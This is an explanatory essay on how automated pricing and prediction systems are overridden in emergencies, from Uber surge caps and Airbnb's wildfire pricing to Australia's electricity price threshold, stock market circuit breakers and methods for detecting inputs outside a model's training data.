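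The city responds that Airbnb itself sets and advertises the price whenever Smart Pricing is on. Judge Robert Broadbelt did not need to settle that point to let the case proceed. *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires* (Stempel, 2026) reports that he ruled that even if hosts set the prices, the city had adequately alleged that Airbnb broke the law by advertising those prices and charging for the rentals. *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (Los Angeles City Attorney, 2026) announced the ruling on 30 June. At this stage the court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would violate the law, so it has not found that Airbnb overcharged anyone.

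Airbnb was much better placed than its hosts to apply the override, whatever the court decides about liability, because it could do so once for two counties. If the hosts are the operators, thousands of people, some of them evacuees, each had to learn of the declaration, work out 10% above the old price and check what the software was charging.

Other companies' software also kept raising prices. Blueground rents out furnished flats and advertises an algorithmic pricing model. Price histories examined in In These Times' *As Fires Rage, L.A. Activists Put Price-Gouging Landlords on Notice* (2025) show that it raised prices on at least nine Los Angeles listings by 10.3% to 30% from 10 to 12 January. The city sued Blueground in February 2025, alleging that some of its rents had risen by more than 50%. An emergency declaration changes the law at once, but pricing software keeps using its old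 settings unless someone changes them or has already programmed it to respond.

### A company's own watch desk

A company can have its own staff look for emergencies instead of waiting for officials. Its response time then starts when those staff hear of the event, which makes the company's own descriptions of its speed hard to interpret.

On 17 September 2016, a bomb injured dozens of people in Chelsea, a neighbourhood of Manhattan, and Uber's fares nearly doubled. The company told Roberts (2016, *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*) that it had removed the increases almost immediately after learning of the explosion. The bomb went off at about 20:30, and Uber tweeted about the suspension some 75 minutes later, at 21:46, according to the time encoded in the tweet's identification number. Roberts puts the explosion at around 21:30, which would shorten the gap to about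 a quarter of an hour. Staff may have stopped the surge before or after they tweeted. Uber's account could be true in either case, because it leaves out how long the company took to learn of the bomb.

The London Bridge attack, on 3 June 2017, has the best record of times. CNNMoney's *Uber criticized for surge pricing after London terror attack* gives those for the emergency call, the police response and Uber's two decisions, and Snopes gives those for the public warnings:

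- **22:08** The emergency services receive the first call. Within eight minutes, police shoot the three attackers dead.
- **22:28** The Metropolitan Police post their first advisory on Twitter.
- **22:37** London Ambulance Service officers tweet a warning to avoid the area.
- **22:50** Uber suspends surge pricing around the scene of the attack.
- **23:40** Uber extends the suspension to all of central London.
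- **03:58** The police publish their first statement on their website.

The detection delay was 42 minutes from the first emergency call and 22 minutes from the first police tweet. Riders experienced up to 42 minutes of surge fares, and one complained of a 2.1 multiplier. If Uber's staff depended on official public warnings, they could not have acted in the first 20 minutes, and reacting faster could have shortened the delay by at most 22. To shorten it further, they would have needed an earlier source of information, such as press reports, a call from the police or the jump in ride requests.

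Uber told Snopes that it had suspended surge pricing a few minutes after the first media reports and before the first police statement. The claim about the police statement is true only of the one on the police website, which appeared five hours after the suspension.

Uber suspended surge pricing across central London 92 minutes after the first call about the London Bridge attack. People leaving an attack on foot soon reach streets outside a small suspension zone, where the higher fare still applies. ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* reports that some users complained of surge pricing after midnight, which contradicts Uber's account unless they were outside the centre. Uber made rides from around the affected area free, and refunded riders the next day.

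In both cities, local teams had made the decision. In September 2018 Uber moved it to a new Global Security Center outside Washington, DC, which ran around the clock. *Uber Tasks Centralized Response Team With Monitoring Prices During Disasters* (Edelstein, 2018) describes its staff as security and disaster specialists who together spoke a dozen languages. In *Uber is overhauling the way it responds to emergencies and natural disasters*, Carla Gray, then Uber's global head of physical security, told Hawkins that staff considered what local authorities were telling them, whether people nearby were in danger and how far they trusted the information. She said they had capped prices in "probably over 20 incidents" in the previous week, including a large fire in Calcutta, a reported shooter in Maryland and a plane crash in Texas.

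Those examples have little in common, and the main advantage of a watch desk is that its staff can respond to an unfamiliar emergency, such as a plane crash, even if nobody listed it in advance.

Uber's current protocol still lets staff decide whether to cap prices. *Looking Out for the Uber Community During an Emergency* describes four regional security centres that operate 24 hours a day. If staff at one of them conclude that a major emergency is possible, they investigate and "may immediately cap trip pricing" in the area. They can therefore act on a suspicion, which makes sense because a mistaken cap on a few streets does limited harm if staff lift it within half an hour. But the protocol sets no level for the cap and no maximum delay, so nobody outside the company can say when staff have been too slow.

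The arrangement was publicly tested on 12 April 2022, when a gunman attacked passengers on a Brooklyn subway train during the morning rush, starting at around 8:30 (Jeong, *As Demand Rises After NYC Shooting, Prices Soar*). *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022) reports that fares spiked after the city sent emergency alerts telling people to avoid the area. City A.M.'s *Uber and Lyft U-turn following New York shooting surge charge* reports prices from $70 for rides out of Sunset Park, the neighbourhood around the station. Uber and Lyft turned off surge pricing there, Uber added a citywide cap, and both promised to refund or adjust fares.

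Davalos gives no time for the suspension, so it is unclear from this case whether the centre acted faster than the local teams had before it. The alerts that sent riders to the app were public, and Uber could have programmed its software to cap fares in any area named in such an alert and let staff lift the cap if it proved unnecessary.

Staff on a watch desk may fail to suspend surge pricing because they don't hear about an event or don't regard it as an emergency. Suspending it can also cause trouble. In January 2017 New York's taxi drivers went on strike at JFK Airport, where crowds were protesting against President Trump's immigration policy. Morris (2017), in *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged 'Strikebreaking' During Immigration Protests*, reports that Uber's New York account announced on the Saturday night that it was turning off surge pricing at the airport. Critics saw this as an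 attempt to break the strike, and many called for a boycott. Staff at a distant desk may know too little about a dispute to foresee that suspending surge pricing, which protects riders during an attack, can look like taking sides.

### A direct line from public authorities

On the afternoon of 8 March 2023, the digital radio system that connects Sydney's trains with their control centre failed. Every train in the network stopped for 90 minutes, and 250,000 people had to find another way home. The New Daily (2023) reports that Uber's surge pricing started automatically at 14:45 and that the company added a cap at 15:45. The trains got the all-clear just after 16:00, so riders faced uncapped fares for most of the shutdown. One person tweeted a quote of A$216 for a trip that usually cost A$20, and others reported paying up to A$500 for journeys that normally cost about A$40.

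Uber said that Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, had alerted it to earlier citywide problems but not to this one. In a statement to SBS, quoted in *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing*, it said it learned of the outage only "well after it began". It promised to automatically refund anything riders had paid above the cap at any point during the outage.

The missed call explains only part of the delay. Uber says it had been monitoring Sydney's public transport around the clock for several years. Yet when the whole rail network stopped on a weekday afternoon, Uber's watch desk still took an hour to cap fares. Meanwhile, Uber's software had detected the effect of the failure and raised prices. Adam Berry, of the University of Technology Sydney, told SBS that a single line of code could have alerted staff once a price reached ten times its usual level. Uber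 replied that it already had a limit on surge and that some reported prices were "impossible" under it.

The New South Wales government and Uber announced a formal arrangement on 1 June 2023, and the government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* sets out the terms. Uber joins the incident response process of the Transport Management Centre, the state's control room for transport, and Uber's regional security centre gets a clear point of contact there. Surge pricing continues at a limited level so that drivers still have a reason to come, and the limit lasts until other public transport is in place and demand falls. Uber also proposed to message drivers as soon as something goes wrong on the network. According to Uber's own announcement, the government will also send Uber's security team real-time updates.

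Dettre and Costin report in *Aust-first deal limits Uber charges in train meltdowns* that the agreement formalised an existing informal channel. The transport minister, Jo Haylen, said fares would go no higher than twice the regular rate. The state pays nothing, and Haylen said Uber would gain "reputational protection".

In New South Wales, the process starts when the control room identifies a disruption and contacts Uber. The Guardian's *Uber to cap surge pricing in NSW during public transport outages* (2023) reports that officials declare an unplanned disruption and then ask Uber to monitor and limit its prices. This is a much simpler step than declaring a state of emergency, because the people who make the decision are already dealing with the incident. The process was first used the week before the announcement, when a building caught fire on Chalmers Street, next to Sydney's Central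 station. Neither the government nor Uber has said how soon after the fire the cap took effect.

Fares can still roughly double under a surge cap. In January 2025, during a rail dispute and violent storms, Uber capped surge on a Wednesday, and Transport for NSW confirmed that the cap had continued into Thursday. Packer's *'Not fair': Uber fare prices double as trains cancelled amid rail dispute* lists trips that rose from A$18 to A$38 (2.1 times the original fare), A$30 to A$55 (1.8 times) and A$14 to A$35 (2.5 times).

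Two of the three are above the limit Haylen announced, which was twice the regular fare. Uber may still have kept to the cap, since a rider's idea of the normal price may differ from Uber's, and slow traffic in a storm can lengthen a trip. But riders could not check, because Uber refused to say what the cap was. The government was also in a legal fight with the rail unions that week. A cap that eases a strike's effect on commuters helps one side, as it did at JFK, though Packer reports no complaint about that.

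A transport control room that alerts Uber to emergencies can miss events that do not disrupt transport. Police usually hear of an attack first, and Uber's contact in Sydney would learn of it only if the police told the transport centre or if the attack closed a station or a road. The agreement also covers only Uber, in one state. When the government announced it, the state's ride-hailing regulator had yet to explore similar deals with rivals such as DiDi. The agreement also relies on someone in the control room remembering to contact Uber while the network is collapsing, and the informal channel failed at that step in March 2023.

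A company can run all three triggers at once and act on whichever comes first. The watch desk matters most for an event that nobody planned for, because its staff need only suspect that something is wrong. A declaration or a call from a control room comes only after an official has decided that the event qualifies.

### Delays and remedies compared

The cases below are mainly ones that drew complaints, so they give no overall success rate. They leave out Uber's 20 or so caps in a single week of 2018, some of which may have been very quick. They also leave out a 2020 shooting in downtown Seattle, which Jalopnik's *Uber, Lyft Face Criticism Over Surge Prices After NYC Subway Shooting* lists among similar incidents without giving times. Complaints can also be wrong. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, rumours spread that Uber was charging 400 times its normal rate, but according to Hawkins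 it had cancelled surge pricing.

| Event | Trigger | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York blizzard, January 2016 | Declaration or attorney general's advice | No trigger as of 21 January, before the storm | Cap of 3.5 for UberX, ready but not in force |
| Chelsea bombing, September 2016 | Uber's local team | About 75 minutes to the announcement | Surge off in Chelsea; refunds |
| London Bridge attack, June 2017 | Uber's local team | 42 minutes from the first emergency call, 22 from the first police tweet; 92 from the call for central London | Surge off; free rides from the affected area |
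| Brooklyn subway shooting, April 2022 | Companies' own decision; Uber had a 24-hour watch desk | No time reported | Surge off locally; citywide Uber cap; refunds |
| Sydney rail failure, March 2023 | Uber staff, without a call from the transport agency | 60 minutes from the start of surge pricing | Cap; automatic refunds above it |
| Sydney rail dispute, January 2025 | Direct line under the state agreement | No time reported | Cap at an undisclosed level; fares about double |
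| Los Angeles wildfires, January 2025 (Airbnb) | State and county declarations | 8 days to the announced block on increases; no date reported for the Smart Pricing switch-off | Increases above 10% blocked; some prices rolled back; city seeks restitution |

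## Using numerical thresholds: electricity markets and stock exchanges

Ride-hailing companies were slow to cap fares mostly because someone first had to hear of the event and judge it serious. A numerical threshold removes both steps, because the override starts when a number in the system's own data passes a limit. This works at any hour, and nobody has to take responsibility for an unpopular decision. The London Metal Exchange had no daily price limit when nickel prices surged in March 2022, so its staff had to decide whether to stop trading.

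A price threshold triggers the same fallback whatever caused the high price. Electricity can be expensive because of one hot afternoon or because fuel has been expensive for months, and a fallback that suits the first case may be harmful in the second. The people who write the rule choose the fallback in advance with a particular kind of emergency in mind, and in June 2022 Australia's main electricity market had a different kind.

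### Australia's cumulative price threshold

Australia's National Electricity Market covers the country's eastern and southern states. Every five minutes, its software ranks generators' offers from cheapest to most expensive, accepts enough of them to meet demand and sets a spot price for each state. Retailers buy at that price but charge most customers a fixed rate, so a long run of high prices can bankrupt them. According to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, no single price could exceed A$15,100 per megawatt-hour in June 2022, and a cumulative price threshold of A$1,359,100 applied to the sum of a week's prices.

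The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the electricity market, adds up each state's prices over the last 2,016 five-minute intervals, or seven days (*Guide to Administered Pricing*, 2025). If the sum exceeds the threshold, a much lower price cap applies from the next interval. In June 2022 that cap was A$300.

Ninety five-minute intervals (7.5 hours) at the ceiling of A$15,100 add up to A$1,359,000, almost exactly the threshold. If the price is A$50 the rest of the week, about seven hours at the ceiling are enough to cross the threshold, and if it is A$250, less than five hours are enough. An average of about A$674 over the whole week gives the same sum, so a steady price of A$700 would cross the threshold without any spikes. The calculation is the same whether a heatwave or a fuel crisis causes the high prices.

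Two other rules mattered in June 2022. First, AEMO calculates the sum as if there were no cap, so the cap does not bring it down, and the cap can end only at 4 a.m. on a day when the sum is back under the threshold. Second, when a capped state imports power from a neighbour, the neighbour's price also comes down to about the same level, because AEMO would otherwise owe sellers there more than it collected from buyers.

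### June 2022

The market was in trouble well before the threshold was close. According to AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), suppliers delivered too little coal, gas traded at A$30 to A$50 per gigajoule by mid-May, and winter came early. By 14 June, large power plants with about 6.6 gigawatts of capacity, equal to a fifth of peak winter demand, were out of action. On 7 June, Queensland's cumulative price was about A$825,000, and roughly three more hours at the price ceiling would take it over the threshold.

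On Friday 10 June, with the sum close to the limit in some states, generators changed their bids and offered less capacity. By 18:00, Queensland's reserves were so low that one breakdown could have forced blackouts. AEMO had not forecast this. It asked the market for more supply, got no immediate response, and then ordered plants to make 260 megawatts available.

Queensland crossed the threshold at 18:50 on Sunday 12 June, and the A$300 cap applied from the next interval. No watch desk could have applied it faster, but gas prices had jumped at the start of May, so the override came weeks into the crisis. Generators then offered even less capacity, and the uncapped price rose to extreme levels in Queensland and neighbouring states. Prices in those states were often capped too because they were exporting to Queensland, but AEMO still counted the uncapped prices towards their sums. New South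 Wales, South Australia and Victoria all crossed the threshold on the evening of 13 June.

AEMO maintained the electricity supply by ordering power plants to run. Its orders covered about 3,500 megawatts on 13 June and close to 5,000 megawatts on each of the next two days. AEMO expected that without these orders and its other emergency measures, supply would at times fall short by up to a third of peak winter demand.

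The cap also worsened the shortage through its effects on large industrial users and the undersea cable between Tasmania and Victoria. Large industrial users often cut their consumption when prices spike, and on 10 June they had reduced the evening peak in New South Wales and Victoria by about 630 megawatts. With the price capped at A$300, they had much less reason to do so. Tasmania's price was uncapped, so the cable made large losses whenever it carried expensive Tasmanian power to Victoria, where the price was capped. On 14 June its owner stopped offering capacity for exports to the mainland.

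The sum of prices also could not fall back below the threshold, because AEMO had to count the prices that would have occurred without its orders to generators. So little capacity was on offer that this hypothetical price was at the ceiling in 56% of intervals in New South Wales. By 15 June, Queensland's sum had reached A$9.7 million, seven times the threshold. The software was also failing. AEMO entered its orders as constraints, which often contradicted one another, and about 200 intervals in three days needed a manual fix, compared with one or two in a normal year. At about 14:00 on 15 June, AEMO suspended the spot market in every state.

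During the suspension, prices came from a published schedule that could not exceed A$300. AEMO kept issuing orders, sending generators 110 notices on 17 June alone. But the schedule's low prices did count towards the sum, which fell as the extreme prices passed out of the seven-day window. Normal pricing returned at 4 a.m. on 23 June, and the suspension formally ended the next afternoon. AEMO never had to cut off customers against their will, but on 13 June the main link between Queensland and New South Wales ran above its secure limit for about an hour.

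### Why the A$300 cap failed

The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) traces the cap to 2008, when A$300 per megawatt-hour was above the running costs of the great majority of plants. Nobody had indexed it to inflation. A gas plant that burns 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour spends A$100 on fuel for each megawatt-hour when gas is A$10 per gigajoule, well below the cap. When gas is A$40, it spends A$400 and loses A$100 on every megawatt-hour it sells at the capped price. The AEMC's *Amending the administered price cap* (2022) put the capacity with running costs between A$300 and A$600 at 3,500 to 5,900 megawatts.

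Many plants were also short of fuel. A generator with half a day's coal normally saves it for the evening peak by bidding high, so that the software calls on other plants first. The council argues that under the cap, the software ran plants harder than their fuel stocks allowed however high generators bid, so generators withdrew the capacity and left AEMO to decide when to use it. The council represents generators and has an interest in this account, but AEMO's report confirms the low coal stocks and daily energy limits at major New South Wales stations.

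The rule's designers had been thinking of summer heatwaves, in which a cap applies for a few hours or days and prices then fall by themselves. The override promptly applied the same price cap to a fuel shortage, a situation unlike anything they had planned for.

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) investigated the generators' motives through compulsory interviews, emails and recorded phone calls. It found that some generators' withdrawals had contributed significantly to the conditions that forced AEMO to issue orders, and that several generators appeared to have given little or no thought to the wider system. It accepted that saving scarce fuel may have been a reasonable cause for withdrawing, but was less convinced by the fear of selling at a loss, because a compensation scheme existed for such losses. The rules did not oblige generators to offer their capacity.

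Compensation was also central to the argument over whether to raise the cap. Some energy users and traders told AEMC that the cap was adequate and that the confusing compensation process was the problem. One trader, Pacific Energy, pointed out that compensating a few expensive plants costs less than letting them set the price for everyone. If demand is 25,000 megawatts, for example, and 1,000 of them come from plants that cost A$450 per megawatt-hour to run, raising the price for all generators from A$300 to A$450 costs buyers an extra A$3.75 million an hour. Compensating only the expensive plants costs A$150,000 an hour.

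AEMC replied that buyers can use contracts to insure themselves against high spot prices but not against compensation bills. It also thought a higher cap would keep plants in the market and make a second suspension less likely. Texas regulators had reasoned similarly when they ordered prices raised to the ceiling during a 2021 winter storm. The compensation scheme's record gives AEMC's position some support. The scheme eventually paid out A$35.7 million, but a generator deciding on 13 June whether to run at a loss could not have known how much it would recover or when.

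### What Australia has changed

AEMC doubled the cap to A$600 from 1 December 2022 and later extended that level to June 2028. It has also raised the threshold, which it lists as A$2,225,900 from July 2026, alongside a ceiling of A$23,200. That threshold is equivalent to eight hours at the ceiling, or an average of about A$1,104, and will rise to 8.5 hours in July 2027.

New South Wales crossed the threshold again on 8 May 2024. According to AEMO's *Administered price cap activated in NSW* (2024), there was enough electricity to meet demand when the A$600 cap began. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2024* (2024) records that the cap ended at 4 a.m. on 15 May. This is encouraging, but the episode is a poor test of how A$600 would work in another fuel crisis, because the price spikes coincided with breakdowns at major plants.

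AEMC's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (April 2026) recommended keeping the A$600 cap until 2032, still without indexing it, although the ceiling and the threshold rise with inflation every year. It argued that indexing is unnecessary as long as the cap covers the running costs of the most expensive plant in use, which a review every four years can check. However, fuel prices rose from ordinary to unprecedented levels in well under four years before June 2022.

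The review also acknowledges that long periods of moderately high prices can trip the threshold. It considered counting only prices above a level such as A$300, but past prices suggested the results would be similar, and generators with market power might hold prices just below that level. A window shorter than seven days would start and end the cap sooner but trigger it more often. The review did not change the form of the rule.

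A separate rule change does address how the cap spread in 2022. A state that exports to a capped neighbour can reach its own threshold because of prices its generators never received (AEMC, 2026). From 1 November 2028, the cumulative price will be calculated from the prices they do receive. AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Calculating the cumulative price) Rule 2026 No. 1* (2026) also excludes prices set during a suspension. Those prices brought the cumulative price back down in June 2022, so without them the market could restart after a similar suspension with the cap still on.

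### Price bands and trading halts on US stock exchanges

Stock exchanges use thresholds to stop trading for a few minutes. Electricity markets cannot do this because people need power continuously, but most shareholders can wait a quarter of an hour. The halt gives them time to find out what has happened, and it does not require officials to guess the right price in advance.

US exchanges limit price swings in single stocks with a system called limit up-limit down, which they introduced in 2013 after the "flash crash" of May 2010. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares and for some stocks near the close. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price drops to $95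 and stays there for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches as many as possible at one price. It can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are too unbalanced.

Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen since the previous day's close:

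| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 5,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, if before 15:25 |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 15:25 |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares plunged, US markets opened to a flood of sell orders. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, while the index itself was down about 5%.

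Traders normally keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and many reduced or stopped their trading. Each band applied to a single security, regardless of the effect on others that depended on its price. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the index did not fall 7%. The index's published level was also partly out of date because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that trading in a paused stock resumes everywhere only after the main exchange's auction.

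The market-wide halt was first triggered under the current levels in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Prices did not always recover afterwards, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down. But it never reached the 13% level, and the market reopened in an orderly way on all four days. Nobody had to foresee a pandemic when writing the rule, because pausing trading does not require a particular view of what is wrong.

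### China's four days

China introduced its own market-wide halt on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and its loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening, and the second came about two minutes after trading resumed. The market was open for less than 15 minutes in all that day. That evening the securities regulator suspended the rule, saying it had done more harm than good and citing a "magnet effect".

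The American thresholds are much further apart than the Chinese ones. After a 7% halt in New York, the index has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the second halt, which also lasts only 15 minutes. In China, a further fall of two points after the first halt stopped trading until the next day. Investors there who might need cash therefore had a strong reason to sell in the first minute after the pause, even with no new information about any company.

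### Whether a halt brings itself on

In the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt rush to act before it, which pushes the price to the threshold. Generators in Queensland may have done something similar when they reduced the supply they offered two days before the cap, since lower supply raises prices and makes the sum of prices rise faster. AEMO's report records the timing but does not establish that the approaching cap caused the change.

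In stock markets, too, it is hard to tell what a threshold causes. A market that has fallen 4% in an hour is often still falling for ordinary reasons, such as bad news that is still spreading or lenders forcing investors to sell. Some prices would therefore fall past 5% even without a trading halt at that level. China's record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved on the same two days without the rule.

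One way to separate a magnet effect from ordinary momentum is to predict each price change from the changes just before it, then test whether closeness to the limit adds anything. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) did this with five-minute data from Taiwan, where a share could move at most 7% a day. Prices accelerated towards the upper limit more than their recent movements predicted, but the evidence was weak near the lower limit, where a panic would show. The test will also mistake momentum for a magnet effect if momentum naturally strengthens during large moves and the model doesn't account for it.

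*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), avoids that problem by comparing a theoretical market with and without a halt. The more optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They cannot reduce their debts while trading is stopped, so they sell as a halt becomes likely. The halt makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. Ordinary momentum cannot explain the difference, because the two markets are otherwise identical. But the basic model contains no panic, faulty algorithm or missing information that a pause could correct, so it shows a harm from halts without weighing it against their benefits.

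The evidence against a magnet effect comes mainly from markets with short pauses. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual studied the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a price limit starts an auction of a few minutes. They found no sign that prices accelerated towards the limits. An industry working group that reviewed the March 2020 halts in the United States also found little sign of the effect. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was very little earlier trading to study.

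These results are compatible if the rush to trade depends on what traders stand to lose by being late. They lose little in a five-minute auction, because they can still trade in it, but much more if a further move of two percentage points would close the market until the next morning. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the length of the halt in one market, but it is a good reason to keep the first pause short and the next threshold far away.

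## Noticing that a situation lies outside the model's training data

A price threshold triggers the same cap in a heatwave and in a fuel crisis, so someone or something else has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The model's own output may contain a sign, such as low confidence. A separate detector can compare new inputs with the training data. An operator can listen to the news, ring the police or read a file that neither the model nor the detector uses.

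### Unusual inputs, and ordinary inputs with a new meaning

The Sydney siege may have produced similar numbers of ride requests and available cars to a concert, and a detector that uses only those counts can miss such an emergency. Suppose requests near a concert hall typically jump to 400 when a show ends. The detector would flag an evacuation that produced 3,000 requests, but not a bomb near the hall that led 400 people to request rides. A detector sensitive enough to flag the bomb would also flag every typical concert.

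The problem also occurs outside pricing. According to *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), software without access to the right answers can detect only a change in the inputs, not a change in how the inputs relate to those answers.

The detector could flag the bomb as unusual if it had an extra input, but someone has to think of that input beforehand. For example, the hall's calendar would let it flag 400 requests on a night without a concert, and a feed of police alerts would work even during a concert.

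### Model confidence

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, first calculates a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *k* = e^(score of *k*) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The model's confidence is the highest probability it outputs, and the detector flags any input for which this is below a threshold. This assumes that the model's confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs.

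Models often fail to detect that an input lies outside their training data, because they have no way to answer "none of these". A classifier that knows only cats and dogs might give a photograph of an aeroplane a score of 4 for cat and 0 for dog, which translates to 98% confidence that the aeroplane is a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better formula won't fix this, because confidence reflects uncertainty about which known class fits, not whether any of them does.

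Researchers tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. The opposite error was common too. The models gave low confidence scores to photographs that showed several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training images.

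### Distance from the training data

A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Most such methods compare features, which are the numbers a neural network calculates just before its final layer. A common version has four steps:

1. Engineers run the training examples through the network and record their features.
2. For each class *c*, they calculate the average features, μ_c. They also calculate a matrix, Σ, that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
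3. For a new input with features *z*, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class and keeps the smallest: D(*z*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ.
4. It flags the input if D(*z*) is above a threshold.

With a single feature, D is the square of the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. If an area averages 200 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 50, an hour with 400 requests is 4 standard deviations above the average, so D is 16.

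A distance score can detect an unfamiliar input only if the input's features are also unfamiliar. But a network learns features that help it tell its own classes apart, and these may not distinguish anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat. When they used the distance score to detect photographs of dogs, it achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

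Using only the most informative features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Engineers would therefore need examples of an emergency before it happened to choose the right features. Adding a class for "anything else" has the same weakness. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Similarly, a ride company's detector trained on past floods might recognise the next flood but miss a hostage crisis.

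### Disagreement among several models

Engineers build a deep ensemble by separately training several models with the same design. Each model starts from different random settings and receives the training data in a different order. The average of the models' predictions for a new case is the final prediction, and a wide spread among them is a warning that the case may lie outside the training data.

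The method assumes that the models will differ where they have no data to guide them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns models that replace engineering simulations, warns that this assumption needs checking in each application. If training leads all the models to similar solutions, they can agree closely on a wrong answer.

Ensembles did well in recent tests on unfamiliar inputs. In *probly* (2026), they clearly beat a single model at separating ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar ones. Evidential models, which are single networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty, were among the worst. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used hospital records, treating intensive-care patients as familiar and newborns as unfamiliar. Disagreement among five models reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.70 for confidence. So in about a quarter of pairings of a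 familiar patient with a newborn, disagreement was higher for the familiar patient, although any nurse could tell the two apart.

Disagreement between models is much worse at finding the cases a model gets wrong than at finding cases outside its training data. Suppose three models estimate the chance that a video is fake. For one video, all three estimates are 50%, so the verdict is no better than a guess. For another, the estimates are 99%, 99% and 60%, which average 86%, so the verdict is probably right. A reviewer who starts with the videos that have the most disagreement would check the second video before the first, even though the first verdict is more likely to be wrong.

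In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) measured this effect by comparing disagreement with entropy in simulations. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the average prediction and is highest when that prediction is 50%. When reviewers could check a tenth of the cases, ranking by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by entropy. The data were artificial, so the gap may differ for real detectors. But a company has to decide whether it wants a warning of unfamiliar situations or of likely mistakes, because the best score for one can be poor for the other.

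### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Engineers set aside calibration cases with known answers, score how badly the model's output fits the known answer in each case, and find the score that 90% of the cases fall below. For a new case, the list contains every possible answer that scores below that limit. A long list shows the operator that the model cannot narrow the case down.

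The 90% guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that new cases and calibration cases are like random draws from the same pile. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that a change in the mix of cases is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the lists contain the right answer in 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones. If a quarter of the calibration cases are hard, the overall figure is 90%. If an emergency makes 80% of new cases hard, the figure falls to 79%, even though the model is the same and neither kind of case is new.

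Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight tasks from a supply-chain dataset on records from before February 2020 and calibrated them on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models produced lists of possible answers that were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. After July 2020, the lists contained it only 12%, 14% and 22% of the time on three of the tasks, and between 73% and almost 100% on the other five. The lists also became shorter on the three worst tasks, so an operator who took a short list as a sign of certainty would have trusted the models most on the tasks where they were least reliable.

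Three standard tests for changed data gave a positive result on all eight tasks, but the strength of the result was almost unrelated to how much performance the model lost. A model's dependence on a single input was a better guide. At least two of the three failed models relied mainly on a sales document's number, which changes with each new document. Engineers can measure this dependence before an emergency. The pattern held across 16 tasks in nine fields, but mainly for one family of models. One of the eight supply-chain models was also above Lee's cut-off yet lost almost no performance.

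Lee also tried a version of conformal prediction that adjusts its lists as errors occur. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but on one task the lists then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, so they were of little help in choosing one.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose a city has one emergency in 10,000 hours, and a detector catches 95% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it gives about 100 false alarms for the one real emergency:

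share of alarms that are true = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 9,999) = 0.9%

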